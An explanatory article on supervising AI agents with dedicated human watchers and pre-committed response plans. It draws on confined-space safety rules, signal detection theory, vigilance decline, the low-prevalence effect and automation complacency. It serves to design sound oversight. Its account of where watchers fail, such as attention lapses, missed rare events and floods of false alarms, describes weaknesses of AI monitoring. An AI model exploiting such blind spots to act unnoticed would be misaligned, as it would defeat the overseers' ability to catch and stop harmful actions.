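# Dedicated human watchers and pre-committed response plans for overseeing AI systems

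## What dedicated watchers and pre-committed plans are

A dedicated watcher is a trained person whose only duty during a shift is to monitor a system and start a response when something goes wrong. A pre-committed response plan is a written rule that an organisation agrees on before any emergency. It specifies which sign, called the trigger, leads to which action, who takes that action and how fast. Some dangerous workplaces have combined the two for decades. The combination is also one way to supervise AI systems, especially AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running software, with little human input.

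Suppose a company lets such an agent work inside its computer network. A dedicated watcher would follow the agent's activity on a screen and do nothing else. Under the plan, if the agent tries to log in to a machine outside its assignment, the watcher cuts its network access within one minute and then phones a named engineer. The watcher does not have to spend that minute working out whether the attempt was innocent or whose permission to ask.

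The watcher has no other job because someone with a second job will sometimes be busy with it when a warning sign appears. The plan is made in advance because people who have to invent a response under pressure may act too late or make matters worse.

### The attendant outside a confined space

Outside AI, workplace safety rules for confined spaces combine a dedicated watcher with a pre-committed plan. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates entry into tanks, silos, vaults, pits and similar places that workers can enter but not easily leave. If such a place has a serious hazard, such as bad air or loose grain that can bury a person, it is a "permit space", and entry normally requires a written permit. An attendant must stay outside and monitor anyone who is inside. OSHA (1993) required this because people outside usually cannot see an entrant who collapses. Many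 of the accident summaries it had collected described workers who went in alone and were not found until it was too late.

OSHA's *Permit-required confined spaces* (2018), the text of the rule in that year's federal code, requires the employer to ensure that the attendant performs "no duties that might interfere with the attendant's primary duty" of monitoring and protecting the people inside. At the hearings before the rule, a grain mixer described the danger of giving a watchman other work. His employer often sent him as watchman while a colleague cleaned a bin. If he was also running grain and had to shut it off, he left the colleague alone for perhaps five minutes, long enough for a fall or a crushing accident to kill him.

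The grain mixer's union wanted attendants only to stand by, but OSHA let them pass tools to the people inside, which keeps them in touch with the job. It did not let them repair equipment. One firm that commented on the draft argued that a little activity also keeps the attendant from getting bored, and boredom matters in a job where detection tends to worsen as the watch goes on (the vigilance decrement). So the attendant is not strictly a dedicated watcher. The rule bars only work that could draw attention away from the people inside, and it even lets the entry supervisor, who authorises the job, double as attendant.

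The plan half takes up more of the text. The permit lists the acceptable conditions in advance, and anything outside them is a "prohibited condition". Some of the limits are numbers: air counts as hazardous if it contains less than 19.5 or more than 23.5 per cent oxygen, or if flammable gas exceeds a tenth of the lowest concentration that can burn. The attendant must order everyone out immediately on detecting

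- a prohibited condition,
- behaviour in an entrant that suggests the hazard is affecting them,
- a danger outside the space, or
- the attendant's own inability to do the job safely and effectively.

Under that last item, a failure of the watching is itself a trigger. The employer must also plan in advance how to summon rescuers, and the permit must list the means of doing so, such as the numbers to call. Employees with rescue duties must practise at least once every 12 months by pulling dummies or real people out of the actual spaces or similar ones.

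Improvisation has done the most visible damage in rescues. NIOSH's *Request for Assistance in Preventing Occupational Fatalities in Confined Spaces* (1986), an alert from the US government's occupational safety research institute, reported that would-be rescuers made up more than 60% of confined-space deaths. The figure predates the rule, but it explains why the regulators cared so much about who enters these spaces.

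Irvin Etter of the National Safety Council testified that a lone attendant finds it very hard not to go in, and that one with training and equipment should be free to enter before a replacement arrives, since that might save a life. OSHA decided against this. Even in an emergency, the attendant has to keep untrained bystanders out, look after anyone else still inside, and tell the rescue team how many people are inside and what happened. Attendants may go in only after a colleague has taken over their post, and only with a rescuer's training and equipment. This can delay a rescue, because a trained person already at the opening could start sooner than a team that still has to travel.

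The employer's procedure can give the attendant the task of pulling someone out with a line, without going in. But OSHA (2000) warned in a letter to a rescue company that any duties added to the attendant's existing ones have a high chance of distracting the attendant from the other entrants.

The attendant does not have to stand at the opening. OSHA (1997) told a union local that electronic monitoring can let one attendant cover more spaces and can do some of the duties better than a person standing outside, but that it should not replace attendants completely. OSHA (2014) accepted an arrangement in which technicians in a control room did the attendant's duties by following air readings and workers' movements on screens, with a field supervisor on site. The condition was that the technicians' other work in the control room did not interfere with those duties. Watching several risky jobs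 at once from a screen is probably the closest the confined-space rule comes to supervising AI agents.

### Approvers, users and people on call

Several other people can supervise an AI system without being dedicated watchers, and discussions of "human oversight" often run them together.

An approver says yes or no to each action before it happens, so the work halts if the approver walks away. A system with a watcher carries on unless the watcher stops it, even if the watcher has left. But approval can become a formality. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe people whose job is to approve a decision that a computer has in effect already made. In their view, this puts a veneer of human oversight on an automated process, even if someone has specified in advance when the human should step in.

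A user who also supervises an AI system has to check it while using it to get work done. For example, a radiologist might read scans with an AI tool and correct its mistakes. The radiologist knows the case well, which helps, but also has a queue of patients, which divides their attention in a way that a dedicated watcher is meant to avoid.

An on-call responder does other work, or sleeps, until an automated monitor raises an alert. Manheim and Homewood class this arrangement as passive, since no human is involved until software flags an anomaly. On-call response is much cheaper than a continuous watch. But the responder never hears about a problem that the monitor misses, and when an alert comes, the responder must first find out what has been happening.

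The same paper gives a reason to have both a watcher and a plan. Preventing failures during operation, which the paper calls control, requires either limits defined in advance or a human judging in real time what is allowed. Where the limits are incomplete, some continuing human supervision is needed. A watcher is needed for dangers that the plan's drafters did not foresee or that a machine cannot detect, and a plan saves the watcher from having to decide every case from scratch.

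### The oversight loop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account, written after a 2025 research seminar and partly in response to laws that require human oversight of high-risk AI. It defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned the role to particular people and trained them for it. Oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having a person present is not enough.

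Overseers work in a loop. They monitor the task, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide what to do (which may be nothing) and intervene, then go back to monitoring the changed situation. In the paper's hospital example, a radiologist notices a false result from an AI tool, judges it a danger to the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. Someone else, such as a clinical safety officer, might run the same loop more slowly, looking at errors over many patients and getting the hospital to suspend the tool for some conditions.

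The framework assigns steps to roles, and one person can fill several roles, so it covers both users who supervise and dedicated watchers. When the researchers tried it on a hiring system with two official overseers, they found that sharing a role carries a risk, because each overseer might leave the responsibility to the other.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish interventions that policies or guidelines determine in advance from those that overseers deliberate "just-in-time", using their professional expertise. A pre-committed plan consists of the first kind. Deciding beforehand saves time and means the watcher doesn't have to argue about what to do, but it works only for situations that somebody imagined. In practice the two kinds mix. The confined-space attendant has a fixed action, ordering everyone out, and some fixed triggers, such as the oxygen limits, but must still judge whether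 something outside the space "could endanger" the people inside.

### Signal detection

A watcher can make two kinds of error: missing a real problem and reporting a harmless event. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and judgment, treats these errors separately. Each event is either a real problem or harmless, and the watcher either reports it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows the number of each for an imaginary watcher who sees 100 real problems and 100 harmless events.

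| | Watcher reports it | Watcher does not report it |
|---|---|---|
| **Real problem** | Hit (84) | Miss (16) |
| **Harmless event** | False alarm (16) | Correct rejection (84) |

The hit rate is the share of real problems that the watcher reports, here 0.84. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the watcher reports, here 0.16. Neither means much without the other, since a watcher who reports everything has a perfect hit rate.

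The theory treats each event as giving the watcher some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Real problems give more on average, but the amounts vary and the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the groups are for this watcher with this display. The response criterion is the amount of evidence the watcher wants before making a report. If the evidence in both groups follows a bell curve of the same width, then

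d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is 0.99 and z(0.16) is −0.99. The watcher in the table has d′ = 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2.

If we tell the same watcher to report anything slightly odd, hits might rise to 98 and false alarms to 50, which gives d′ = 2.05 − 0 = 2.05. If we tell the watcher to report only when sure, hits might fall to 50 and false alarms to 2, which gives d′ = 0 − (−2.05) = 2.05. Sensitivity stays close to 2 in both cases, but the stricter criterion raises the number of missed problems from 2 to 50.

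Undivided attention, training and a clearer display can raise a dedicated watcher's sensitivity. The written trigger in a pre-committed plan mostly sets the criterion, which should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. When OSHA drafted its rule for calling rescuers, companies objected that it would summon them even when workers could easily get out by themselves. The final rule has the attendant call as soon as entrants "may need assistance", and OSHA explained that any doubt was reason enough. Such a lenient criterion makes sense when a missed emergency can kill someone and a false alarm only wastes the rescuers' trip.

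The theory fits some kinds of monitoring better than others. An AI agent's activity is a continuous stream, and the false-alarm rate depends on how one divides that stream into events. A report is also only the first step in a response.

### From a sign to a response in time

The arrangement prevents harm only if the sign is visible, the watcher notices and understands it, someone acts, and the action works in time. Gaube and colleagues list preconditions that match these steps fairly closely. For monitoring, the information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. Information that arrives late or is scattered over several systems does not count as available. For intervention, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action that addresses the risk.

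A chain of fairly reliable links can still fail often. If each of the five links holds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain holds 0.9⁵ of the time, or 59%. The detection-to-intervention gap consists of the cases and time lost between noticing a problem and limiting its harm, so a watcher who is better at noticing problems does not close it.

A chain can fail because it is too slow, even when everybody in it does the right thing. The time budget is the interval between the first detectable sign of a problem and the harm it leads to, and every link uses some of it. In the control room that OSHA considered, air from the confined space travelled through a tube to the detector at about one second for every two metres. Ten metres of tube therefore delayed the technicians' readings by five seconds, which OSHA noted could be fatal in some circumstances.

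## How attention declines during a watch

A response starts when somebody notices a warning sign, and people usually get worse at noticing within the first half-hour of a watch. Psychologists have studied this decline, called the vigilance decrement, since the Second World War. They agree that it happens but disagree about its cause and about which part of the watcher's performance gets worse. The disagreement matters when setting up a watch, because a remedy for wandering thoughts may not help a watcher who has become reluctant to report.

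### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrew on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the US National Research Council's book *Workload Transition*, these observers were extensively trained and obviously motivated, yet they missed more and more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

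Mackworth built a simple imitation of the radar display. A six-inch pointer, like the hand of a clock, moved round a blank white surface in equal steps, one every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and participants had to report this. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or about one movement in 100. Some participants watched for two hours, some for one hour, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

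According to the Research Council's chapter, accuracy in the two-hour sessions fell by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour and then declined more gradually. The drop came this early even though the task was easy. People who took a break after their first half-hour recovered fully.

Mackworth also tried two variations on the two-hour watch. In one, participants had to wait for telephone instructions during the watch. The waiting lowered their performance overall, but they detected many more of the jumps after the only call, which came an hour in and urged them to try harder. In the other, a second board showed an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told the participants to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference.

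The telephone result is hard to interpret because the call both interrupted people and encouraged them. Shalev describes it as a motivating message. In *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, Klein and Feltmate treat it as an interruption that worked like a break, and they note that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Later experiments mostly found a curve of the same shape. According to the Research Council's chapter, the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of the loss occurs in the first 15 minutes. In very demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) also reports that most studies of the time course find a steep early fall, then a plateau or a gentler slope.

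The size of the decline is less certain. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. For stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the decline was small and essentially over in about 35 minutes. Moving displays produced larger declines, which Teichner attributed to eye fatigue as well as reduced attention. Mackworth's pointer moved, so eye fatigue may explain part of his result.

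Teichner also criticized the methods. Few researchers had measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began, so it was hard to tell how much their performance had declined. Many averaged results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the decline, and most gave participants very little practice. He called the decline "more presumed than established". Later research has established it much better, but some of the same weaknesses come up again in the dispute over its cause.

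### What makes the decline steeper

Nearly everything a watcher looks at is harmless, and how fast these harmless events arrive matters a great deal. When events arrive quickly, people detect fewer signals and react more slowly, and their performance usually declines more steeply, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. One reason may be that a slow, regular display lets people rest between events. When Scerbo and colleagues made the timing irregular, so that participants had to look all the time, performance got worse.

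Memory load matters too. In an experiment by Parasuraman (1979), which Klein and Feltmate describe, some participants listened to bursts of noise and reported any that contained a tone, which they could judge from the burst alone. Others listened to a series of tones and reported any that were slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Sensitivity fell only in the group that had both the memory task and the faster rate.

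Watchers also perform less steadily when signals are weak or brief. The Research Council's chapter reports that detection improves as a signal lasts longer, up to about four seconds. When Corcoran and colleagues made the sounds louder halfway through a session, people detected more signals for the rest of it. People also do worse when they are uncertain about when or where a signal will appear, as when signals come at irregular intervals. When signals can appear in several places, people tend to look mostly where signals have been most common.

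Studies of complicated displays have produced contradictory results. Jerison (1963) asked people to watch three displays at once and found that their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. A watcher whose performance doesn't decline can therefore be equally unreliable from start to finish.

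See and colleagues (1995) combined 42 studies, covering 138 experimental conditions, to measure the loss of sensitivity. For each condition, they divided the fall in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last by the square root of the error term, a measure of the variation that time on watch did not explain. The average was 0.71. The table gives their averages by type of task, as Klein and Feltmate reproduce them, with the number of conditions in brackets.

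| Task | Low event rate | High event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compare sights or sounds that are present together | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Compare symbols that are present together | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Compare a sight or sound with one held in memory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Compare a symbol with one held in memory | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

These figures show that speed and memory load interact. When people compared a sight or sound with one in memory, the average loss of sensitivity nearly doubled from the low rate to the high one. But people comparing sights or sounds that were present together lost sensitivity even at low rates, so a slow display with no memory load does not guarantee steady performance. The figures do not convert directly into missed signals, because their unit is unexplained variation.

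Someone who follows an AI agent's activity log probably belongs in the bottom row, because the log is text that can scroll quickly and the watcher has to remember what the agent is allowed to do. Only eight conditions support that row, so it is weak evidence. Displaying the list of permitted machines next to the log would remove some of the memory load.

### Why performance falls

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews are prominent defenders of the view that watching is hard mental work. On this view, a continuous watch uses up a person's limited supply of attention faster than they can replace it. As evidence, *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) mentions that people report a high workload and that measurements of blood flow in the brain are consistent with those reports.

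Others think attention declines because the watcher has too little to do. A monotonous task doesn't hold the watcher's attention, so their mind wanders or they keep responding mindlessly. According to the same survey, passively monitoring an autonomous system can contribute to boredom.

Another explanation is that people keep weighing the task against other uses of their attention, perhaps without being aware of it. While nothing happens, watching brings little reward and the alternatives become more attractive. The watcher could still perform well but puts in less effort. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a version of this in which people disengage or start to explore alternatives unless the task stays useful enough to them.

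These accounts lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Rest | A harder task | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Restores performance, and a longer rest restores more | Steeper decline | Helps only while some of the supply remains |
| Underload and mind-wandering | Helps by breaking the monotony, as another activity might | Gentler decline, if the extra work is engaging | Helps if it keeps thoughts on the task |
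| Rising cost of forgoing other activities | Helps if the watcher can do some of those other things | Steeper decline, unless the task also becomes more rewarding | Can restore performance even late in a watch |

None of these accounts fits all the evidence. Performance declines more steeply with faster displays, as the resource account predicts. But Mackworth's participants improved sharply after a phone call, without any rest, which a theory that they had run out of something does not easily explain. The underload account fits the nearly flat curves from Adams's busy displays but not the results from Jerison's three displays. Motivation has limits, since *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people made mistakes in clock tests of more than two hours.

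Expectations may also explain part of the decline. Before an experiment, participants usually practise with far more signals than the real session contains. They start out expecting many signals and report freely, then report less as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that gave this idea strong support. If it is right, misleading practice sessions cause some of the decline.

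Boredom as humans experience it probably doesn't fully explain the decline either. Jumping spiders also respond less over time, in a pattern very similar to the human one, and caffeine reduces their decline. Klein and Feltmate conclude that several explanations are partly true and often apply at once, which seems the safest reading of the mixed results.

### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses

A watcher who reports fewer real problems may have lost sensitivity, adopted a stricter criterion, or stopped paying attention for part of the time (lapses). Most studies record only the detection rate, and *Beyond detection rate* points out that this makes these causes hard to tell apart.

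Take a watcher who starts with the hit and false-alarm rates of the example in the previous section. Later in the watch, hits fall from 84% to 70%. Each of the three changes can produce exactly this fall:

| | Hits | False alarms | Calculated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 70% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 70% | 7% | 2.0 |
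| Later, with lapses one-sixth of the time | 70% | 13% | 1.6 |

In the last row, the watcher reports nothing during a lapse and otherwise performs as well as at the start. Hits are therefore 84% × 5/6, or 70%, and false alarms are 16% × 5/6, or about 13%. These rates give a lower d′, so lapses can look like a loss of sensitivity even though the watcher still discriminates just as well when looking.

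Researchers disagreed as soon as they applied signal detection theory to the problem. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers adopted a stricter criterion but did not become less sensitive, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Parasuraman's experiment with tones seemed to reconcile these results, since hits and false alarms fell in every group but sensitivity fell only when the task was both fast and dependent on memory. Swets reviewed about 30 further applications of the theory in the 1970s and found that the criterion consistently became stricter. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. See and colleagues then found losses of sensitivity across a much wider range of tasks.

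Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that many of these losses were artefacts, because participants in modern vigilance tasks raise so few false alarms that the false-alarm rate has little room to fall.

Suppose a watcher raises no false alarms among 500 harmless events early in the watch and none among 500 later. The formula for d′ cannot use a rate of zero, so the researcher substitutes a small one, say 0.1%, for both periods. If the hit rate falls from 84% to 70%, d′ appears to drop from 4.08 to 3.61. But the watcher may have become stricter about raising alarms, with a true false-alarm rate that fell from 0.1% to about 0.02%. d′ would then be unchanged, but 500 events per period are too few to detect the drop in false alarms.

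To test this, Thomson and colleagues had participants read words and report any that named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For another group, the other words included lures, which named creatures without four legs and appeared as often as the targets. The lures caused more false alarms, so the false-alarm rate had room to fall. When the researchers compared only targets and lures, they found that the criterion had become stricter but sensitivity had not declined. The same people's data appeared to show a loss of sensitivity when the analysis included all the words.

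Fraulini and colleagues objected to the argument on theoretical and methodological grounds. Klein and Feltmate agree that the argument ignores large parts of the literature, and point out that its title limits the claim to "modern" tasks.

McCarley and Yamani (2021) instead plotted how often people detected signals of different strengths, early and late in a session. People who lapse miss even obvious signals, while those who adopt a stricter criterion need a stronger signal before they report it. If people lose sensitivity, the curve flattens because their reports depend less on signal strength. McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three changes. But when other researchers applied the method to a large existing dataset, they found lapses in place of the loss of sensitivity, and Hemmerich and colleagues report that only the criterion and lapses have been robust predictors in later studies.

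There is therefore good evidence that watchers become stricter about what they report and that their attention lapses. A loss of sensitivity is harder to prove, though it remains plausible for fast tasks that rely on memory. A pre-committed plan can help keep watchers from becoming stricter if its trigger names a plain fact, such as a login to a machine that is not on the list. Such a trigger leaves less room for the criterion to drift than an instruction to report anything suspicious, but it does not help when the watcher's attention lapses.

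### Breaks, feedback and better displays

Most of the decline comes in the first half-hour, so most of it would still occur if a watch were cut from four hours to two, and breaks have to come sooner. Mackworth's watchers recovered fully when they took a half-hour break after half an hour of watching, but a rota on that pattern needs two people for every post.

Shorter breaks can help as well. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants watched a clock for double steps and also pressed buttons when lights flashed. People who worked without interruption detected fewer double steps over time and reacted more slowly to the lights. Both effects were much smaller in a second group, which had a 30-second interruption every five minutes, or about a tenth of the session. In another study, people reacted more slowly over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. An interruption after 40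 minutes made them faster again, and a longer interruption helped more.

Rotating a watcher to a different screen would cost less than giving the watcher time off. But these experiments interrupted the watch, so they do not show that watching something else is a rest. The theories disagree about whether it is. A change of screen should help if attention declines because of boredom, but if watching uses up a limited supply of attention, the watcher would keep using it up at the new screen.

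Mackworth also found that telling people how they were doing could reduce or eliminate the decline. But feedback requires knowing the right answers, and in a real watch nobody knows about a problem that everyone has missed. Supervisors can still give feedback by planting tests whose answers they already know.

The display can also help. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that people do not detect fewer signals as a watch goes on if the signals stay in place. If a warning remains on the screen until someone acknowledges it, a watcher who looks away for ten seconds loses ten seconds of the time budget but can still catch the problem. The Research Council's chapter adds that people perform better when a signal reaches them through both sight and sound. These aids work only for signs that software can recognise and highlight, so they don't help a watcher catch what the software misses.

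Training can make detection more automatic. After several hundred practice trials, people in Fisk and Schneider's study could recognise the signal with little effort, and they performed steadily throughout the session. Performance declined only in tasks that still needed deliberate attention. It is harder to train people this way for a danger nobody has seen before.

A watcher who has lost sleep may be slow from the first minute of a watch. The psychomotor vigilance task measures how quickly people react to a timer that appears without warning. Klein and Feltmate report moderate to large effects after the loss of about four hours' sleep, even in versions of the test that last three minutes. A rota that schedules breaks but ignores night shifts would not address this.

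A watcher who must confirm at intervals that they are awake can learn to do so without paying attention. Railways have long used pedals that the driver must hold down and alarms that the driver must acknowledge. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) reviews early studies in which drivers learned to respond to these devices automatically, even when their vigilance and awareness of the situation had degraded. An "I'm still here" button for someone watching an AI agent would probably have the same weakness.

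### Laboratory tasks and real watches

Volunteers who stare at a clock hand for an hour have little at stake, and their attention may decline more than that of professionals. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) notes that many laboratory vigilance tasks are boring and have a low workload. Office workers often have busy and stressful jobs, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to them.

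The objection is weaker for dedicated watchers than for office workers, because an employer who removes every duty except watching creates something quite close to the laboratory task. This protects the watcher from distraction, but the job can still be bad for attention. The firm that told OSHA a little activity would keep confined-space attendants from getting bored was worried about this problem.

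Experiments may exaggerate the decline because the practice session leads people to expect too many signals. An experienced watcher already knows that real problems are rare, so their performance might decline less over a shift, but only because they applied a strict criterion from the start. Experiments may also understate the decline in other ways. Sessions typically last 30 to 60 minutes, and some of the classic ones had about 30 signals an hour, while a real watcher may go for weeks without seeing one.

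The earliest field evidence comes from radar crews, who missed more submarines as their watches went on, before any psychologist had built a clock test to study the problem. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review of sentry duty for Sandia National Laboratories, also traces the problem to combat. Industrial studies provide some further support. They made up about half of the roughly 30 studies that Swets reviewed in the 1970s, and he still found that watchers became stricter over time about what they reported as a signal, while large losses of sensitivity were unlikely.

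Hemmerich and colleagues cite a figure that attributes almost a third of fatal road accidents to inattention. This figure does not show that drivers' attention declined over time, because a driver can be inattentive in the first minute of a journey.

Measuring the decline in a real job requires data on the problems watchers missed as well as those they caught, and on how far into the watch each one occurred. Ordinary incident records rarely contain all of this. The case that watchers' attention declines in real jobs is fairly strong, but the laboratory percentages are a poor guide to how much any particular watcher will miss.

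## Why rare failures of reliable systems are missed

As a system gets more reliable, the person watching it sees fewer real problems and becomes more likely to miss the ones that remain. Someone who almost never sees a problem comes to expect none, and then looks less carefully or wants more evidence before reporting anything. Because almost everything on the screen is harmless, even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alerts than real ones, so people learn that an alert usually means nothing. Breaks do not solve this, because it can happen even to a rested watcher who has just started a shift.

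### The low-prevalence effect

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer spend most of their time on images of healthy women. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a prevalence of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. In the standard laboratory search task, by contrast, half the images contain a target.

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues tested whether rarity itself makes people miss things. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this "low-prevalence effect" in searches for letters, skin lesions, road hazards and weapons in baggage X-rays.

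In most of these searches, the image stays on the screen until the person moves on. The searcher can still give up too early, or look straight at the target and dismiss it. So although keeping a warning on the display helps against the vigilance decrement, it does not fully prevent these misses.

Professionals miss rare targets too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These figures alone do not show how much rarity contributes, since some tumours and well-hidden weapons would be hard to find at any prevalence. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which both trained radiologists and US airport screeners missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

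Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may stop searching sooner because they nearly always find nothing, or they may need stronger evidence before reporting a target. For moving displays, which are closer to live monitoring, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects the idea that people give up too early. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at 10% and 50% target prevalence and attribute the misses mainly to mind wandering.

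A stricter criterion can be a sensible response to the odds. Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A watcher who catches 90 of those but wrongly reports 1% of the harmless actions makes about 10,000 errors. A watcher who sleeps through the whole shift makes only 100. Signal detection theory gives a rule for keeping the total cost of errors as low as possible: report an event if

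(probability of this evidence from a real problem) / (probability of this evidence from a harmless event) > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the prevalence. If both errors cost the same and one action in 10,000 is harmful, the evidence has to be 9,999 times likelier to come from a real problem. If a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, the right-hand side falls to about 1, and the watcher should report anything that looks even slightly more like a problem than like normal activity. Unless a written trigger or clear instructions reflect how much worse a miss is, watchers will probably drift towards a criterion that fits the odds alone.

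Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. Wolfe's group tried seven, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that raised detection was showing people bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback after each answer, and this also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues add that people did no better when an eye tracker showed them which parts of the image they had not looked at, or when the items appeared in two halves. Results for adding a second searcher are mixed.

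Taylor and colleagues did eliminate the effect by asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was there. When there was one, people frequently picked it, so they can probably find some of the targets they miss when asked whether a target is present. But this instruction produces a suspect for every image, and when Gillies and Kosovicheva had people decide afterwards whether the suspect was a target, the effect returned. Someone watching an AI agent could likewise name the most suspicious action in every ten minutes of its log, but would still have to decide whether to stop the agent.

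### Automation complacency

In the searches above, people did all the looking themselves. Watchers often supervise software instead, which catches most problems, and they have to notice when it misses one. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less because it has usually worked.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a simple flight simulation. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and also kept fuel tanks at the right level. The pointers on four gauges sometimes drifted off centre. A computer normally detected and corrected the drift, but when it failed, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

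Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. For half of the constant-reliability group, the computer always caught 14 of the 16 faults, and for the other half it always caught nine. For the variable-reliability group, it alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes. The researchers warned everyone that the computer was not completely reliable, but also told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

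After 40 minutes, the variable group was catching more than 80% of the faults that the computer missed. The constant group's detection stayed low, although both groups had done equally well when they watched the gauges without the computer's help. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's fault detection. The constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group. Both groups did equally well on the other tasks, so the variable group did not detect more faults by neglecting those tasks.

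Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with this simulation and 40 people. Again, people detected far fewer failures when the computer's reliability was constant than when it varied, and the difference appeared after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

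This is one of the best experimental arguments for giving watchers no other work. It also raises doubt about the word "complacency", because the people who missed failures had instructions to concentrate on something else and may have just been following them.

A dedicated watcher may still become complacent and come to expect nothing to happen, despite the result for people with a single task. Failures in these experiments were frequent. Even at its better level, the computer in the 1992 experiment missed two faults every ten minutes, and a session lasted only half an hour. A watcher who sees one real problem a month gets far fewer reminders that the system can fail. People in Mackworth's clock test also mostly had no second task, and they still missed more signals as the watch went on.

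The experiments also don't show directly that a better system is harder to watch. People in the constant group did about equally badly whether the computer caught 14 faults or nine. They did badly because its reliability stayed constant. The researchers thought complacency could still do harm if the computer caught more than 99% of faults, but they did not test this.

A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Taking over from the automation for a while may help. In an experiment by Parasuraman and Mouloua (1996), people detected few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. Some of them then did the automated task by hand for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures once the automation resumed. Someone watching an AI agent could likewise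 do a sample of its work by hand, but they would have to stop watching while they did it, and they could only do work they know how to do.

### When most alerts are false

Even if the watcher stays alert and unbiased, low prevalence causes trouble for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose an AI agent takes one million actions, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. The watcher catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

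- There are 100 harmful actions, and the watcher catches 90 of them.
- There are 999,900 harmless actions, and the watcher wrongly reports 1% of them, or 9,999.
- The watcher therefore raises 10,089 alerts, of which 90 are real. That is 0.9%, or about one in 112.

In general, if p is the prevalence, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

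A watcher with these rates is very good, with a sensitivity (d′) of 3.6, compared with 2 for the imaginary watcher in the first section. Yet if each alert takes one minute to check, confirming 90 real problems takes 168 hours, or more than four working weeks. The table shows what happens when one number changes at a time.

| | Harmful actions | Caught | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
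| Original example | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Hit rate of 100% | 100 | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| One action in 100,000 is harmful | 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

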